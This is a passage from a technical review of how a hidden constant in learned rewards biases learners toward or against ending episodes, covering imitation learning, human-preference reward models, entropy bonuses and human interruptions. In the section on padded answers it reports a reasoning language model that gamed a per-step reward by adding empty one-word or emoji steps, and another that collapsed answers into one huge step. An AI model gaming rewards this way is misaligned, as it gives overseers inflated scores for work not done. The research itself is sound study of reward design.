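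The search may have rediscovered the survival bonus rather than found a better formula. The game used for selection ends when the player loses, which put any formula that encourages quitting at a disadvantage. Chirra and colleagues repeated the search once on the same game and once on Breakout, and list the top five formulas from each of the three runs. Thirteen of the fifteen never go below zero, and the other two never go below about -0.03. None of them gives the large penalties for bad imitation that the negative and logit rewards do.

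A comparison with formulas derived from other divergences provides stronger evidence. All three alternatives below give zero reward at a perfect match and negative rewards for pairs that the learner visits more often than the expert does.

| Task | Episode length | Discovered | Squared Hellinger | Pearson χ² | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | variable | 0.66 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
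| Breakout | variable | 1.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Ant | fixed | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| HalfCheetah | fixed | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.49 | −0.01 |
| Hopper | fixed | 1.65 | 1.49 | 0.90 | 1.59 |
| Reacher | fixed | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Walker2d | fixed | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.91 |

The squared Hellinger reward is √u − 1, where u is ρ_E/ρ_π. It averages 1.02 on the five robots, slightly more than the discovered formula's 1.00, but does no better than a random policy on the two games. The logit reward shows the same split. Early termination probably contributes to this difference between the robots and the games.

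An easy test would be to drop the −1 from the Hellinger reward, leaving √u, which is never negative. If √u worked on Asterix and Breakout, the sign would fully explain the failure. Chirra and colleagues do not report such a run.

Survival bias cannot be the only reason for the discovered formula's advantage, however. Its mean score was significantly higher than those of the formulas in the starting population on the robot tasks, where episode length is fixed and a survival bonus cannot produce an advantage. Its median was slightly below the logit reward's, and the logit reward beat it on Reacher, but it was more likely than not to beat each of the older formulas on a randomly chosen robot task.

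Chirra and colleagues attribute the gain to how the formula treats poor imitation. Most of the log-ratios they measured lay between −1 and 0, and they associate values near −2 with random behaviour. The next table shows what fraction of a perfect imitator's reward a learner gets at those values. It includes the two factors of the discovered formula, D and ½[tanh(ℓ) + 1], which they also tested separately.

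| Reward | At a perfect match | At ℓ = −1 | At ℓ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.50 | 54% | 24% |
| Positive | 0.69 | 45% | 18% |
| ½[tanh(ℓ) + 1] | 0.50 | 24% | 4% |
| Discovered | 0.25 | 13% | 1% |

On Space Invaders the discovered formula did best, ½[tanh(ℓ) + 1] came second and D came last, as one would predict from the last two columns. All three formulas lie between 0 and 1, so a difference in sign cannot explain this order. The HalfCheetah results give further support. There, the learner with the discovered formula ended up choosing its actions less randomly than one with the positive reward, and about as randomly as one trained on the true reward.

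In a game that can end early, though, the two explanations overlap, because a formula that gives almost no reward for random behaviour also gives almost none for surviving alone. To collect the same undiscounted total as a perfect imitator, a learner at ℓ = −2 has to survive about five and a half times as long with the positive reward, and more than a hundred times as long with the discovered formula. So part of what looks like a cleaner signal in Space Invaders may be a weaker survival bias, and only the results on fixed-length tasks separate the two explanations.

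Replacing a reward formula that has negative values with one that has none raises the score on Asterix and Breakout from about zero to between 0.5 and 1.0. Replacing the positive reward with the discovered one, under the standard regularisation, adds only 0.09 to 0.16 on the three games. This smaller gain depends on the regularisation. Chirra and colleagues tried five settings for the discriminator, including no regularisation, and the positive reward had the higher overall score in two. With weight decay, the positive reward reached 1.44 on Asterix, more than twice the discovered formula's 0.66 under the standard setting.

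The discovered formula has also never been tested on a task like EarlyTerm−. In the three-state example, where the expert goes straight to the goal, a perfect imitator would earn 0.25 on each of its two steps, for a return of 0.50 at γ = 0.99. One detour would raise that to 0.74, even if the backward move earned nothing. Cutting the reward for bad imitation does not help here, because the learner gains by repeating a step the expert took.

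## What the bias shows about hidden assumptions in learned rewards

Neither changing the shape of a reward formula nor training the discriminator determines how much an ordinary step should be worth compared with the end of an episode, so the person who writes the formula decides this, usually without meaning to. Other reward-learning methods can have the same problem when several reward functions fit the data equally well, the algorithm picks one by convention, and the learner's behaviour depends on the choice. In adversarial imitation, these reward functions differ by a constant on every step before termination, while the reward for termination stays at zero. Some methods without a discriminator also leave this constant undetermined.

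### Comparing clips of equal length

One common way to learn a reward is to ask people which of two recordings they prefer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of simulated robots or Atari games. They trained a reward function r̂ to predict the answers, assuming that a person prefers clip 1 with probability

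P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(Σ₁ r̂) / (exp(Σ₁ r̂) + exp(Σ₂ r̂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(Σ₂ r̂ − Σ₁ r̂))

where Σ₁ r̂ is the total predicted reward in clip 1. Only the difference between the totals matters. If the clips have k₁ and k₂ steps, adding c to the reward of every step changes that difference by c(k₁ − k₂). For clips of equal length this is zero, so every value of c predicts the same answers, however many comparisons people make.

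Christiano and colleagues shifted the learned rewards to have a mean of zero, noting that the position of the rewards is "underdetermined by our learning problem". This shift would be risky in a task that could end early, as would the rescaling that Sestini and colleagues used.

They had removed all variable-length episodes, which prevented the problem, although they gave a different reason for doing so. They found that termination conditions "encode information about the task even when the reward function is not ...", and they wanted human feedback to be the learner's only guidance. On the robot tasks, they replaced termination with a penalty for leaving the permitted range of poses, which the learner had to discover from the comparisons. The Atari games still restarted after a loss, but the program hid lost lives and game endings from the learner, so play looked like one continuous episode.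 *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) suggests that fixed horizons may have become common in this field partly because preference learning performs poorly without them.

### Clips that continue past the end

Knox and colleagues describe a fix that resembles DAC's wrapping. If an episode ends in the middle of a clip, the program fills the remaining steps with self-loops in an absorbing state, whose reward is fixed at zero. Suppose two clips each have three steps, and one terminates after its first step. Adding a constant c to the reward of every live step raises the terminated clip's total by c and the other's by 3c. The predicted log-odds therefore change by 2c, so people's answers now contain information about c.

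*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) reports that, without this repair, the standard preference model does "catastrophically poorly" in grid worlds, with both human and synthetic preferences.

The repair depends on what people judge when they compare clips. The logistic formula assumes that they add up the rewards in each clip. Knox and colleagues think it more likely that people judge by regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. A short clip of a robot walking away from its goal may contain the same rewards as a clip of it walking towards the goal, but most people would prefer the second.

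If people do judge by regret, a program that assumes they add up rewards learns an approximation of the optimal advantage:

A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s)

Q* and V* are the values under the best possible policy, so A* is zero for the best action in each state and negative for the others. With the exact A* as the reward, the best available reward is zero everywhere, including after termination, so the learner gains nothing by prolonging or shortening an episode. But a learned approximation may have a maximum slightly above or below zero, and training on equal-length clips of steps before termination cannot correct a shift that applies to every state.

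The effect of such an error depends on the total reward around each loop, meaning a sequence of steps that returns to the same state. Without discounting, the learner has no reason to finish the episode if it can repeat a loop with a positive total. If every loop has a negative total, it has to finish. Adding a constant c to the reward at every step changes a loop's total by c times its length, so a small constant can switch the learner from one behaviour to the other.

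Knox and colleagues tested this on 90 small grid worlds, in 1,080 training runs. They compared a learner that used the approximate advantage as a reward with one that took the action with the highest approximate advantage, a choice that doesn't change when a constant is added to every advantage. The two performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers correctly predicted which learner would do better from the sign of the best loop's total and whether the true best policy finishes.

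Adding the absorbing steps brought the maximum in each state closer to zero, but not to zero, and Knox and colleagues warn that an arbitrary bias towards or against termination often remains. They are inconsistent about which learner benefits from the steps. In the main text they write that the steps barely affect the learner that acts on the advantage directly, but in a figure caption they report a significant improvement for that learner and almost none for the other. The problem also affects how researchers report results. In a delivery task, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) applies a discount factor of 0.999 because a policy trained on a badly learned reward can avoid termination forever, which would give it a true return of minus infinity.

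### What the data could determine

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies how much of this ambiguity would remain even with unlimited data. For each kind of data, it works out which changes to the reward would leave the data the same. For each use of a reward, such as finding the best policy, it works out which changes would leave the result the same. The data are sufficient for a given use if every change that leaves the data the same also leaves the result the same.

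In an endless task, adding a constant c to the reward at every step is a form of potential shaping, so it doesn't change which policies are optimal. Skalse and colleagues require the potential to be zero in terminal states, which generally rules out adding a constant in tasks that can end early. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more general requirement, that any potential remaining at the end of an episode must not depend on the learner's actions.

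*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers tasks with a fixed number of steps by letting the potential change over time. A constant c in the reward then corresponds to a potential of c times the number of steps left, because at any given time every policy has the same number of steps left.

Adding a constant to the reward is also harmless when chatbots are fine-tuned from human preferences in the usual way. Knox and colleagues explain that these methods treat each complete response as a single step with a single reward, so the constant raises every response's score equally.

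The theorems of Skalse and colleagues have the following consequences for a task where actions affect episode length and termination is worth zero. The first row instead comes from the logistic formula above, because Skalse and colleagues leave limits on clip length to future work.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What they determine about the constant |
|---|---|
| Comparisons of equal-length clips of live steps | nothing |
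| Comparisons of clips of every length | its exact value |
| Comparisons of complete episodes | its exact value |
| The policy of a perfect expert | a range of values |
| The policy of an expert with a known degree of randomness | its exact value |

The comparison results assume that people's mistakes follow the logistic formula exactly, which no real group of people does. But the last two rows matter for imitation because they show that demonstrations contain information about the constant. A perfect expert who finishes at the first opportunity shows that continuing is not worthwhile, which rules out a reward of +1 per step. An expert who sometimes continues by mistake reveals more, because mistakes become rarer as they lose more reward.

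GAIL's discriminator loses much of this information by comparing equal numbers of steps from the expert and the learner. Survival bias in imitation therefore comes more from the algorithm than from the data. In preference learning with equal-length clips, the data never contained the information, so a better algorithm could not recover it.

In a task that never ends, even a great deal of data can't determine the constant added to the reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that observing an expert in two suitably different environments can determine the reward only up to this constant. The constant does no harm until someone uses the reward in a task that can end. If a researcher trained a reward on the continuous version of Hopper used by Christiano and colleagues and then used it in the standard version, which can end, the constant would start to matter,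 and the comparisons used to train the reward would not show whether it was right.

### Answers padded with empty steps

Language models that solve problems step by step can have a version of survival bias. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small model on mathematics problems with a reward for the correct answer plus a score for each reasoning step, which was a second model's estimate of whether the step was correct. The trained model learned to add steps that contributed nothing. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote five sensible steps that each scored 0.93 or more, and later added steps of a single word or an emoji. These scored 0.12 to 0.20 each, but the total reached 146.42.

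The level of these scores is meaningful because the training labels define zero and one, whereas the level of a preference model's scores is arbitrary. Using these scores as rewards relies on the hidden assumption that a step's probability of being correct is also a suitable reward for adding it. An empty step with a 13% score is probably bad, but adding it still gives more reward than stopping.

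Gao and colleagues propose two corrections. One subtracts a threshold from every score and caps the result at zero, so extra steps can never increase the total reward. The other uses the difference between neighbouring steps' scores as the reward. When these differences are summed, most terms cancel, as in potential-based shaping, and the total stays bounded however long the answer is. Both corrections stabilised training.

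A poor correction can create the opposite bias. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a language model trained with a baseline that penalised answers with more steps, and the model eventually wrote each answer as one enormous step. *ProRL* (2026) also reports difficulty correcting the bias, in a recommender system that builds a path of recommendations. With positive rewards per step, its paths soon reached the maximum length of about ten. Subtracting the estimated average reward removed this effect, but a fixed offset worked only within a very narrow range.

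### The entropy bonus

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds another constant, or something close to one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines its objective as the expected discounted sum of

r(s,a) + α·H(π(·|s))

The second term is the bonus for randomness that SQIL also uses. The entropy H is the average of −log π(a|s) over the policy's actions, and α is its weight. Designers include the bonus to keep the learner exploring, but ordinary code adds it only while an episode is running, so it also changes the value of ending the episode. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, call this effect reward inflation.

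With a finite number of actions, entropy is never negative, so the bonus always favours longer episodes. With continuous actions, entropy can also be negative, because a probability density can exceed 1. A uniform choice over an interval of width w has entropy log w. For a robot's motor commands between −1 and 1, this is 0.69, and for commands between −0.25 and 0.25 it is −0.69. Expressing the commands in units four times as large therefore turns a reward for staying alive into a penalty of equal size, although the robot and its movements are unchanged.

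The sign of the entropy bonus can also change during training. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used maximum-entropy algorithm, can adjust α to steer the policy's entropy towards a target. Yu and colleagues set that target at −1 for a task with one action dimension, where a policy that starts out uniform has an entropy of 0.69. The bonus therefore starts as a reward and can end as a small penalty.

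That task was a row of five positions in which each step gave a reward of −0.05 until the learner reached the far end. With α fixed at 0.2, the initial bonus was about 0.14 per step, so the learner gained about 0.09 for each step it delayed finishing, and SAC made almost no progress. When SAC could adjust α, it succeeded, but slowly. It learned well when modified either to leave the bonus out of the value estimates or to subtract the bonus's running average. When the far end was an ordinary state instead of a terminal one, all three versions did equally well, as the theory predicts.

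A simulated two-legged walker avoided falling by doing the splits and staying there until the time limit, collecting the bonus. The bonus had become very small by two million steps, but the walker had still not fully unlearned this behavior. An incentive that fades during training can therefore have a lasting effect.

The size of the problem varies by task. Yu and colleagues found little difference between SAC and the modified versions on Hopper, Ant and Walker2d. But standard SAC did much worse on two robot-arm tasks that never terminate, so its entropy bonus must also do harm in ways unrelated to episode length.

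The treatment of the bonus after termination even affects what someone would infer from an expert. Suppose a task has one live state, where the expert can either continue or stop, and every live step earns k. At α = 1, a maximum-entropy expert continues rather than stops with log-odds γV, where V is the value of the live state. Solving for k when the expert stops with probability p gives

k = (1/γ)·log((1 − p)/p) + log p

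Each stopping rate corresponds to exactly one k, so the expert's behaviour determines the reward's level. An expert who stops half the time has k = −0.69. But this calculation assumes that the entropy bonus ends at termination, as it does in SAC. Skalse and colleagues model a terminal state as an ordinary state with zero reward, where the expert still chooses between actions and earns the bonus. With two actions there, k is higher by log 2, so the same expert has k = 0.

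### Defect or useful knowledge?

Such a constant makes it hard to tell what a learner got from its data. It can raise a score without any contribution from the expert, and it can change with the code or the units of an action. On this reading, it is simply a defect that researchers should remove before drawing conclusions.

The other reading is that most real tasks come with some knowledge about endings, and a learner may as well use it. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) give the best evidence for this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They studied offline learning, in which a program learns from fixed recordings and cannot try actions itself. On Hopper, they replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. The resulting policies often did better than the policy that produced the recordings, and kept the robot upright for longer.

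The explanation combines two biases. Offline algorithms are pessimistic about states outside their data, which encourages the learner to stay within the data. Recordings of bad behaviour also tend to be short, because a fall or a safety intervention ends them. A policy that stays within the data for a long time therefore has to avoid falling, whatever the rewards are. This could be useful where good rewards are hard to write, but Li and colleagues caution that the bias in the data may conflict with what the user wants, in which case even the correct reward would not produce the right behaviour.

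They also recommend training with deliberately wrong rewards as a routine test to measure how much of a result comes from these biases. This is the offline counterpart of running GAIL with an untrained discriminator. The test makes the two readings easier to reconcile, because a researcher can keep a helpful bias and still report how much it contributed.

It seems better to keep such assumptions where they suit the task, and to state them. Scherer and colleagues do this when they describe shifting a learned reward below zero for tasks that end in success. Readers can see from that description that the method assumes ending is good, and so would be wrong for a walking robot. The log 2 in GAIL's reward implies the opposite assumption, but readers have to derive it.

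### Endings as evidence of what people want

A designer can also learn what an ending means instead of assuming it, especially when a person decides when to stop. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, propose the termination Markov decision process for this purpose. A person watches the learner, for example as a passenger in a self-driving car, and each action adds a hidden cost to the person's running total. The probability of stopping the episode at step h is

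1 / (1 + exp(b − (c₁ + … + c_h)))

where c₁ to c_h are the costs so far and b sets the person's basic tolerance. With b = 4.6 and no costs, the person stops the episode on about 1% of steps, which has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.99. (The paper gives the stopping probability itself as the discount factor, apparently a slip.) If every step costs 0.1, the probability rises to 2.7% after 10 steps and 50% after 46.

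The learner estimates the costs from every step, whether or not the person stops it there. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated cost of each state-action pair shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of visits to that pair. If costs do not depend on time, adding a constant to all of them would make interruptions more frequent as an episode goes on, so these data can determine the overall level of the costs, which equal-length clips cannot. The method clearly outperformed simpler alternatives, including a direct penalty for each termination, in driving and arcade games.

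The method still assumes that an interruption is bad. Task rewards lie between zero and one and stop at termination, so an interruption always reduces the learner's total reward. This is reasonable if people interrupt because they are unhappy. But if a passenger stops the car because it has arrived, the program would wrongly treat the stop as a complaint, unless it handled arrivals separately.

*Arrive and Survive* (2026) uses a simpler signal, a single bit that records whether the learner has failed. It trains learners to reach goals by predicting which states they will visit later, and finds that ordinary training overestimates policies that fail early because it doesn't account for the visits lost after a failure. The same missing occupancy separates the practical version of GAIL from its theory. Restoring it improved survival and success in reaching goals.

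*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* treats emergency stops as truncation, so the critic still counts future reward after a stop. Each stop incurs an explicit penalty e, and the critic's target is −e + γV(next state). The stop still counts against the action that caused it, but the designer sets the size of the penalty, instead of it being whatever reward the learner would have earned in the rest of the episode.
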